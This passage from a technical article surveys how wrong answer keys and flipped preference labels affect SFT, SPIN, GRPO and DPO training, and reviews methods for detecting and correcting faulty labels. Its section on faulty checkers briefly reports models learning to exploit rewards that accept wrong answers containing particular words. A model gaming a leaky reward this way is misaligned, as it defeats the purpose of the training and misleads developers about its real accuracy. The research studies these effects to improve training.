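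We also can't compare the earlier experiments on wrong labels in SFT with those on flipped preference pairs, because they used different models, tasks and error rates. Random flipping also reverses some pairs while leaving similar ones correct, whereas SPIN ranks the reference first in every pair, including all those whose references share the same kind of error.

A direct test could take mathematics questions with verified answers and replace a known share of the answers, once at random and once by a rule such as adding up every number in the question. SPIN normally follows SFT, so the fair comparison is between SPIN and more SFT, starting from the same model and using the same references and equal computing time, including the time SPIN spends writing answers. Researchers would then test both models on new questions of the affected kind and record the probabilities of the correct answer,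 the rule's answer, and all other answers. The last probability would reveal damage from likelihood displacement, which a count of copied errors would miss.

The calculations above predict that the methods will differ little after very short training, and that the difference will grow within each round as SPIN keeps suppressing correct answers it has marked as rejected. They don't predict which method would make more mistakes on new questions. That depends on how far each method's changes spread from the training questions to similar ones, which a calculation for a single prompt can't show.

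## Reinforcement learning against a wrong answer key

SFT and SPIN train a model on the stored answer even if the model would never have written it. Reinforcement learning against an answer key can reward a wrong answer only if the model writes that answer itself. So a wrong key may have no effect, or it may reward a mistake the model already tended to make.

### One group of eight

In GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised with its R1 model, an attempt $i$ that earns the reward $r_i$ has the *advantage*

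$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers the balloon question eight times, writing 6 seven times and 9 once. Because the key is 9, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The wrong answer gets an advantage of $(1-0.125)/0.33 \approx 2.65$, and each correct answer gets −0.38. Other groups work out as follows:

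| Answers of 9 in the group | Advantage of each 9 | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none written | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none written |

The model learns nothing from a group if all eight attempts match the key or if none do. In any other group, GRPO penalises a correct 6 as much as a wrong 14, since neither matches the key. GRPO also applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, so if the model reached 9 by adding up all the numbers in the question, that reasoning is reinforced along with the answer.

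### How the push differs from copying

If we treat each answer as a single token again, we can compare GRPO with SFT. The average push on the score of 9 is the share of 9s in the group times their advantage, which equals $s$. Averaged over many groups of eight, this gives:

| Probability of 9 | Groups with any signal | Average push on 9, GRPO | Push on 9, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.003 | 1.00 |
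| 5% | 34% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 34% | 0.12 | 0.05 |

SFT changes the model most on answers the model is very unlikely to give. GRPO changes it very little on those answers, and most when the model is about as likely to give the answer as not.

This makes wrong keys less influential at first. For example, if the model gives the correct answer 90% of the time on 1,000 questions and 100 of the keys are wrong, a right key produces an average push of 0.21 and a wrong one 0.12. The wrong keys then supply about 6% of the total push, compared with about half in SFT. But their share can grow to two thirds if the model reaches 99% on the questions with right keys and gives the stored wrong answer half the time on the others.

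### Wrong keys that the model never matches

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key *inactive* if the model never writes the stored answer and *active* if it sometimes does. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive errors, they replaced the key with text the model was unlikely to produce. For active errors, they replaced it with a wrong answer the model had just written. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests, on which the model started at 24.8:

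| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive errors, the model still improved a great deal by learning from the remaining 80 problems, but with 90% active errors it ended up worse than it started. Inactive errors still wasted the model's attempts on questions from which it could learn nothing. The active errors were harsher than those in a real answer key because they changed along with the model's answers. A wrong answer stored in a real key stays the same, and the model may stop giving it.

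### Large gains from wrong answers

In 2025, two studies suggested that wrong rewards hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each training problem 64 times and took its most common answer as the label. They kept only the problems where this label was wrong, then rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching it. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for training on correct answers. Even rewards assigned by coin toss raised the score by 21.4 points.

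Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied reversed rewards in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500; it reached 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed with rewards reversed on 30% of questions.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gains from training on them must come from something else. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with any of the rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more.

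A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, which in GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 1% only to 1.2%, but from 90% to 100%. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability across possible outputs, and does not extract useful information from the rewards.

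Another possible cause, suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word or nearly so when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the network.

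Shao and colleagues' own results also limit the claim. Wrong and random rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. Even Qwen clearly gained more from rewards for correct answers on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff. The other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Lv and colleagues' starting score of 4.82% also looks very low. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model before training, presumably with a different prompt, so much of the rise to 72% may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

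### Were the wrong labels wrong?

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers. Eight of the 20 labels in their first sample were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

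To remove such cases, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then checked the supposedly wrong label against the list, first with a program and then with GPT-5. They inspected samples of 100 by hand and revised the instructions until they found no mistakes. They removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels. If GPT-5 Pro made a mistake, they could drop a label that really was wrong, but this would only make the dataset smaller.

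They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these labels and, separately, on correct ones. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in score was smaller at lower error rates, down to 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

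The correct labels hidden in the old dataset explain only part of the earlier result. Removing them widened the MATH-500 gap between training on correct labels and training on wrong ones from about 5 points to 9. If training on correct labels raised the score by about 29 points in both studies, training on labels that were all wrong still raised it by about 20. Shao and colleagues were therefore right that much of the gain doesn't depend on correct answers, but their results don't show that correct answers are unnecessary.

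Zhu and Kang also found that the model earned 149% more reward on average with the wrong labels than with correct ones. The labels came from the model's own mistakes, so it could match them easily, and training strengthened those mistakes. Its answers became shorter, and when it could try each problem several times, it solved fewer than before training.

Labels chosen at random from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. This is surprising because the model should rarely match such labels. Perhaps the model learned only from lucky guesses. In Zhu and Kang's groups of 16, a single match gets an advantage of about 3.9, even if its reasoning is poor.

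### Human errors in database queries

To test the effect of real mistakes, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The model writes a query and earns the reward if that query returns the same result as the stored one. One researcher reviewed 600 randomly chosen training items and proposed corrections, which another checked. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

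Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. Training on the originals lowered scores by 5.7 to 12.1 points compared with training on the corrected items. They used a test set that another group had corrected, since the original test would have marked some of the same errors as correct. Other researchers have made a similar comparison with corrected medical calculations from MedCalc-Bench.

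BIRD is stronger evidence about ordinary datasets than the mathematics experiments, because its errors are mistakes people made rather than errors researchers chose. But its error rate is unusually high. If the drop in score were proportional to the error rate, making 10% of the queries wrong would lower the score by about 1 to 2 points, close to the 1.5-point drop in mathematics.

### Why the results differ

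*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. The team trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, replacing some of the correct reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the reference answers wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those from training on correct answers. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama did worse in those subjects once the share of wrong answers reached 50%, as did Qwen on the puzzles.

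The type of error can't explain the disagreement with Zhu and Kang, because both groups used the model's own wrong answers. The choice of model also explains little, since Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments used a Qwen model trained heavily on mathematics, which should be among the most tolerant of errors in the answer key.

The error rates and the comparisons explain more:

| Study | Wrong signal | Share wrong | Cost compared with correct training |
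|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Model's own answers, some of them correct | 100% in name | 5 points |
| Lv and colleagues | Reversed rewards | 40% | 4 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | Model's own wrong answers | Up to 30% | Little in most settings |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Model's own wrong answers | 100% | 8.5 to 10 points |
| Zhu and Kang, BIRD | Human errors | 62% | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

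Linear interpolation between Zhu and Kang's average losses at 10% and 100% wrong labels gives a loss of about 3 points at 30%, which Rahman and colleagues could reasonably describe as close to correct training. At higher rates, the two papers emphasise different results that can both be true of the same model. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that Qwen still improved on its starting score, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far it fell short of correct training.

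Rahman and colleagues also trained only on problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. This left out problems that would have taught the model nothing, so the right keys in their data probably had more influence than in an unfiltered dataset.

Differences between models matter more within Rahman and colleagues' study. On mathematics, Llama earned almost the same training reward regardless of how many keys were wrong, which suggests that it memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones. Its written reasoning also often failed to support its correct answers. After the researchers trained a Llama model on more mathematical text and then on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning improved it even when 70% of the keys were wrong. So a model that already reasons well can tolerate more errors, but it would probably still learn more from correct keys.

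### The threshold between learning and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask when a faulty reward still improves a model. Their answer depends on the *true-positive rate*, the share of right answers that earn the reward, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that do. The difference is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A right answer earns $J$ more than a wrong one on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $s$, so the difference in advantage is $J/s$. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers wrongly, then in the simplest version of the theory it changes over time as

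$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. If it is below zero, they become more common, and at exactly zero there is no consistent change.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, in groups of eight attempts, and flipped the test results at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training:

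| $J$ | Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the theory predicts. At the same $J$, rewarding wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones.

Rad and colleagues also predict that a positive $J$ below 1 only slows learning, so longer training would reach the same accuracy. Their runs were too short to confirm this. Their theory predicts a lower final accuracy if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Tülu 3's does. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with such a penalty and a fixed training budget, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

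Rad and colleagues decide independently for each attempt whether to flip its result, so a correct program that is denied the reward once can earn it on another attempt. A wrong answer key makes the same error every time. For the balloon question, a correct 6 never earns the reward, so the true-positive rate is 0. Half of the imagined model's wrong answers are 9, so the false-positive rate is 50% and $J$ is −0.5.

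Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions from earlier have wrong keys like this one. Over the whole dataset, 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong answers earn the reward, so $J$ is 0.85. This positive average predicts that the model will learn to answer correctly, but on the 100 questions with wrong keys, the reward favours the wrong answer. If all questions of one type have keys that follow the same wrong rule, $J$ is negative for the whole type, and training on similar questions can't correct the error.

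*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests errors that follow a pattern, using faulty checkers instead of wrong answer keys. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker that also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a checker that also rewarded wrong answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model already used the word and how much using it raised the reward.

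Some consistent errors do much less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks whose original tests accept some incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged, and that the model did not learn to exploit them more over 800 steps.

### Correcting the reward

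If developers know both error rates, they can correct the reward in the same way as the losses in the mushroom example. Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues call this a *backward correction*. For an observed reward $r$, it uses

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

If 10% of wrong answers earn the reward and 20% of right ones miss it, $J$ is 0.7. The correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. A right answer then earns $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 \approx 1$ on average, and a wrong one $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 \approx 0$. As $J$ approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large and training becomes unstable. Developers must also apply the correction after GRPO has standardised the rewards, because standardising afterwards would cancel it.

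Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* needs only the share of right answers that go unrewarded. Developers can estimate this share during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected right answers because of their format. With ordinary checkers, these corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from labelled examples and raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

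All of these corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether an answer is right, not on the question. A wrong key breaks this assumption. In the balloon question, the answer 9 always earns a reward of 1 and the answer 6 always earns 0. The backward correction changes these rewards to 1.29 and −0.14, so the wrong answer, 9, still earns more.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong labels and gave it the true error rates. With 50% wrong labels, neither this method nor four other variants of GRPO improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points across all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on correct labels did. On BIRD, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected queries, and one model did worse with the forward correction than without it.

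Methods from image classification can also make results worse. One common method keeps only the examples with the smallest loss, on the theory that they are probably labelled correctly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with 50% active errors, this method lowered the average mathematics score from 35.5 to 18.1. In GRPO, the loss is often small just because all attempts at a question earned the same reward, so the method kept the questions the model could learn least from.

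### Replacing keys during training

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the only remedy for wrong references was to recheck them. Yang and colleagues try to have the model do this itself. They noticed that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate even on questions with wrong keys, because the model was learning from the other questions. Their method, online label refinement, replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent during training and has usually been the most common one.

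When 50% of the answer keys were wrong, the method raised the average mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9 for active errors and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive ones. With active errors, more than 90% of the answers it selected were correct.

The theory behind the method assumes that the model starts out favouring the right answer over the wrong key, and that training on questions with right keys also improves its answers to those with wrong keys. Both assumptions can fail when errors follow a rule. If every question like the balloon problem has a key that adds all the numbers, training on each one makes the same mistake more common on the rest. The wrong answer could then meet both conditions, and the method might replace even a correct key with it.

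In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained with its own most common answers as its only labels. Its performance improved at first, then fell rapidly after the labels had begun to lose accuracy. Rewarding wrong answers made further wrong answers more likely. Leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable, but the researchers needed the true answers to identify which labels were wrong.

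## Finding suspect references from model predictions and annotator patterns

Checking every reference by hand is expensive, so developers often start with a list of suspects. They can build one from the dataset itself, using models' predictions and, where several people labelled the same items, how those people disagreed. A dataset alone can't prove a reference wrong, so each method also relies on an assumption about errors, usually that they are scattered and hard for a model to predict.

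### Confident learning

The study of ten datasets described earlier found its suspicious labels with a method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The method takes the stored labels and a model's predicted probabilities, and returns a ranked list of suspect labels and an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.

Each prediction must come from a model that did not train on the item, because a model that has memorised a wrong label will confirm it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, and repeat this until they have predictions for every part. Suppose the result for ten photographs of mushrooms is:

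| Photograph | Stored label | Probability of edible | Probability of poisonous | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edible | 0.95 | 0.05 | Edible |
| 2 | Edible | 0.90 | 0.10 | Edible |
| 3 | Edible | 0.90 | 0.10 | Edible |
| 4 | Edible | 0.85 | 0.15 | Edible |
| 5 | Edible | 0.35 | 0.65 | Poisonous |
| 6 | Edible | 0.25 | 0.75 | Poisonous |
| 7 | Poisonous | 0.10 | 0.90 | Poisonous |
| 8 | Poisonous | 0.15 | 0.85 | Poisonous |
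| 9 | Poisonous | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neither |
| 10 | Poisonous | 0.80 | 0.20 | Edible |

The last column depends on a threshold for each class, which is the model's average probability for that class among items labelled with it. The threshold is 0.70 for "edible", averaged over the six photographs with that label, and 0.60 for "poisonous", averaged over the other four. A photograph counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, it counts towards the class with the higher probability. For photograph 9, "edible" is slightly more probable than "poisonous", but its probability of 0.55 is below 0.70, so the method assigns the photograph to neither class. Separate thresholds help when a model is overconfident about one class.

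The next step is a table of stored against likely labels:

| | Likely edible | Likely poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled edible | 4 | 2 |
| Labelled poisonous | 1 | 2 |

The suspects are the three photographs whose likely label differs from the stored one. To estimate the error rate, the method scales each row up to the full number of photographs with that stored label. One suspect among the three counted photographs labelled poisonous becomes 1.33 among four. With the other two suspects, that gives an estimated 3.33 errors in ten labels, or 33%. The method then ranks the suspects by the probability of the stored label minus that of the most likely other label. Photograph 10 comes first at −0.60, followed by photograph 6 at −0.50 and photograph 5 at −0.30.

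Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method can find all the wrong labels and no others. The proof requires the model's predictions to be close to ideal, and it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. That assumption fails when only one of many poisonous species is misidentified, because the chance of an error then also depends on the species.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, the method found 86–88% of the wrong labels, and 67–70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On ImageNet, where the errors are natural, people checked 500 flagged photographs and found a problem with 58% of them, such as several objects in one photograph or overlapping classes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning finds on CIFAR-10 don't match the errors people recognise well.

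The quality of the list of suspects depends on the model that produces it. On Amazon reviews, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang used a simple classifier that can't detect sarcasm. It flagged the one-star review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", although the reviewer surely meant the rating. Removing suspects still seemed to help. In a set of a million reviews, an estimated 24% of them wrongly rated, removing about a quarter raised accuracy from 84% to 90% after 50 passes through the data. But the test reviews kept their original ratings, so part of the gain could come from the model agreeing with similar errors in them.

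Confident learning also needs labels from a fixed list. It can't be applied directly to written solutions, or to an answer key where almost every question has a different answer and a class average means little.

### Training dynamics and influence

*Training dynamics* methods record how a model's loss or margin on each item changes during training. Because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, an item the model learns late or keeps forgetting is suspect. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes one such method, MetaPO, which weights each preference pair by how its margin develops, how much the margin fluctuates and how far the model has moved from its starting point.

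*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's margin with a running average over recent pairs and uses the result to divide a weight of 1 among three possibilities: the stored ranking is right, it is reversed, or the answers are too close to rank. With 20% of the pairs flipped at random, a flipped pair looked more suspicious than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The unflipped pairs may contain natural errors, which would lower this figure.

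The weights are a poor estimate of the error rate. The total weight on "reversed" rose from 26.5% to 47.0% as the share of flipped pairs rose from 5% to 30%. A pair can look suspicious just because its margin is below average, and some pairs will always be below average. Cho, Ahn and Yun warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

*Influence functions* measure how much one item changes the trained model. If $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ are the parameters that training reaches when a small share $\epsilon$ of the data consists of copies of that item, its influence is

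$$\left.\frac{d\theta^*(\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}$$

The output ranks items by their effect on the model, so reviewers can start with those with the largest effect. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) used influence functions to study DPO and four variants, including cDPO, rDPO and Dr.DPO. It proved that under all five, a flipped preference pair keeps its influence even when the model disagrees with it as strongly as possible.

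Influence has little to do with correctness, though. A correct reference can have a large influence because it is the only example of a rare topic. If 500 balloon-type questions all have answers from the same wrong rule, removing one changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the rule from the other 499. Calculating influence directly also takes a lot of computation for a large model, since it requires gradients for each item.

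### Repeated labels and the reliability of annotators

When several people label the same items, their disagreements show who tends to be wrong. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the correct labels and the annotators' error rates together. It uses *expectation-maximisation* (EM), repeatedly estimating the labels from the current error rates and then updating the error rates from those labels.

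In a simplified version with one reliability per annotator, we can start with a majority vote on every photograph and score annotators by how often they agree with it. Suppose this gives Ann a reliability of 95% and Ben and Cara 60% each. Ann calls one mushroom poisonous and the other two call it edible. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is poisonous is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} \approx 0.89$$

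so Ann outweighs the majority. The method then recalculates each person's reliability as the average probability that their labels are right, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Items whose stored label ends up with a low probability are the suspects.

The multiplication assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that Ben and Cara copy every answer from the same field guide, which is right 80% of the time, while Ann works alone and is right 90% of the time. Ben and Cara always form the majority, so the method rates them 100% reliable. Ann agrees with them on $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the photographs, so she gets the lowest score even though she is the most accurate of the three. Further rounds change nothing, because the method now treats the field guide's answers as certain.

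### Three methods for preference pairs

Most preference datasets store one label per pair, so there are few disagreements to compare. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model in training as a second opinion. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the stored ranking and $\eta$ the estimated reliability of the annotator who supplied it. The chance that the label is right is then

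$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If an annotator is 90% reliable and the model gives their ranking a probability of 50%, $w = 0.9$, because the model adds no information. If the model gives the ranking 5%, $w$ falls to 0.32. RE-PO trains on the stored ranking with weight $w$ and on the opposite one with weight $1-w$, so for this annotator the opposite ranking gets more weight once the model's probability drops below 10%. RE-PO then moves its estimate of the annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of their labels.

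Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chatbot answers, was 41.1% with RE-PO and 36.7% with plain DPO. In another dataset, they treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random errors. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are already correct, but a developer with such a model would have little need for the labels. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. Results also varied with the initial guess for $\eta$. On Mistral-7B, a guess of 0.9 gave a win rate of 35.5%, while 0.99 and 0.75 both gave about 31%.

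Hölder-DPO, the method that Fujisawa and colleagues propose, needs neither annotator identities nor clean examples. It multiplies a flipped pair's influence under DPO by $p^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a constant, usually 2. A pair to which the model gives only 10% therefore has a hundredth of its usual influence, and the model can learn from the rest of the data without fitting it. After training, the method estimates the share of wrong labels and flags that many pairs, starting with the lowest $p$. For $\gamma = 2$, the estimate works out as

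$$\hat\epsilon = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } q^2}{\text{average of } q^3}$$

where $q$ is a pair's $p$ divided by the average $p$ of all pairs. If the model gives every correct pair the same probability and every flipped pair zero, the formula returns the exact error rate. But suppose that every label is correct, and that the model gives half the pairs 90% and the other half, which are close calls, 50%. The formula then reports that 13% of the labels are wrong.

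The method estimated that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong, which matches the popular claim, but this figure can therefore include close calls, as the older figures do. Fujisawa and colleagues often found that both replies in a flagged pair had answered a harmful request, so annotators had no clearly better choice. The estimate also depends on $\gamma$. In a test where 40% of the labels were flipped, the method estimated 24% with $\gamma = 2$ and 41% with $\gamma = 6$.

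The ranking was more reliable than the estimated share. In the same test, 93% of the pairs flagged with $\gamma = 2$ had been flipped. Removing the flagged pairs from HH-RLHF also improved models trained with several methods, as judged by GPT-4. But all the tests with known errors used random flips.

The third method, PerpCorrect, compares how probable the chosen and rejected answers are under a model. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, measure this by *perplexity*, which is 2 if the model gives an answer's tokens a typical probability of one half, and 4 if it gives them one quarter. The method takes the natural logarithm of each perplexity and subtracts the rejected answer's from the chosen answer's. If the chosen answer has a perplexity of 4 and the rejected one 2, the difference is 0.69. A large positive difference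 suggests that the labels are swapped.

An ordinary model's perplexities do little to separate flipped pairs from unflipped ones. In a dataset with 20% random flips, the differences for both kinds formed a single hump around zero. Kong and colleagues therefore train a separate model on about 50 pairs known to be correct. With this model, the differences form two overlapping humps. They add the clearest pairs to the training data, reversing those that look flipped, and repeat this until the humps are well apart. They then swap the labels of every pair beyond the point where the two curves cross.

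Fifty pairs can't cover every topic that annotators get wrong. Perplexity measures how expected a text is, including its style. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) say in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* that the method has a blind spot for fluent but invented text. A chosen answer of that kind has low perplexity, so its pair looks correctly labelled.

### An audit with 114 models

With benchmarks, developers can compare many models at once. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates students' abilities and the properties of exam questions from the same set of answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applied it to 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The input is a table of which model matched which stored answer.

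They describe the probability that model $m$ matches the stored answer to item $i$ as

$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model matches by guessing, with probability $c_i$, and a very strong one matches with probability $d_i$. On a sound question, $d_i$ should be close to 1.

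Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from items on which better models tend to do better. They then fit each item twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and once at 0. The item's score is the log-likelihood at 0 minus the log-likelihood at 1. A positive score means that the answers fit better if more able models match the stored answer less often. Of the 19,164 items left after filtering, 874 had a positive score.

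Of the 200 highest-scoring items, 95% had a wrong label, excluding items with no objectively better answer. If we count such items as faulty too, 81% of all 874 flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. There were so many unflagged items that this 3% is roughly 550 items. The method caught about 710, so it missed over 40% of the faulty items.

These figures rest on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each stored answer. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged, but it may still make the same mistakes as the others. A simpler method ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models did not give the stored answer, and 91.5% of its top 200 had wrong labels. Reducing the number of models mattered more, lowering the share of wrong labels among the top 100 from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven.

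Many of the errors came from rules that assigned labels automatically. In the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the stored ranking puts a very short answer above a detailed one to which a model had added factual errors. The method flagged 32% of these items, since a detailed answer with a small flaw can still be more useful than a very short one. It flagged under 1% of the grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K.

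### Learned errors disappear and correct answers get flagged

All these methods become unreliable when a model can predict the errors. Suppose a dataset contains 200 photographs of one poisonous species. Annotators using a faulty field guide labelled 190 of them edible, and a few careful annotators labelled the other 10 correctly. In confident learning, the model that predicts each photograph's label has trained on about 150 others of the same species, nearly all with the wrong label. If it gives "edible" a probability of 95%, none of the 190 wrong labels is a suspect. The 10 correct labels top the list with a margin of −0.90, and a developer who trusts the list would delete the only accurate labels for this species.

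RE-PO behaves the same way when annotators share a preference for long answers. Once the model has learned the preference, it might give a wrong ranking a probability of 95%. For an annotator with a reliability of 90%, $w$ then rises to 0.99 if they chose the long, wrong answer and falls to 0.32 if they chose the short, correct one. The careful annotator's estimated reliability falls as a result. Cho, Ahn and Yun call this risk self-confirmation. They reduce it by starting with ordinary DPO and correcting labels only later and when the evidence is strong. They acknowledge that the margin is still an imperfect guide when the model and its frozen starting copy share systematic errors. A model that has never trained on the dataset avoids self-confirmation, but it helps only where its earlier knowledge is right.

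Land and Bikel found a model that seems to have learned a benchmark's errors. On the preference items that their method flagged, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the stored ranking 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data included 40 million pairs from public sources, which may overlap with the benchmarks, but Land and Bikel could not check whether they do. If most of the strongest models had learned the same errors, agreement with the wrong labels would rise with ability, and the method would treat the items as sound. The method also can't score items on which all the models give the same answer, so Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of these before fitting.

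Such a model may be an unreliable judge of methods for handling wrong labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun report that RE-PO won an average of only 49.2% of comparisons with plain DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, which would mean it brought no benefit. Their main judge was apparently the same Skywork model. They checked some methods' results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not RE-PO's.

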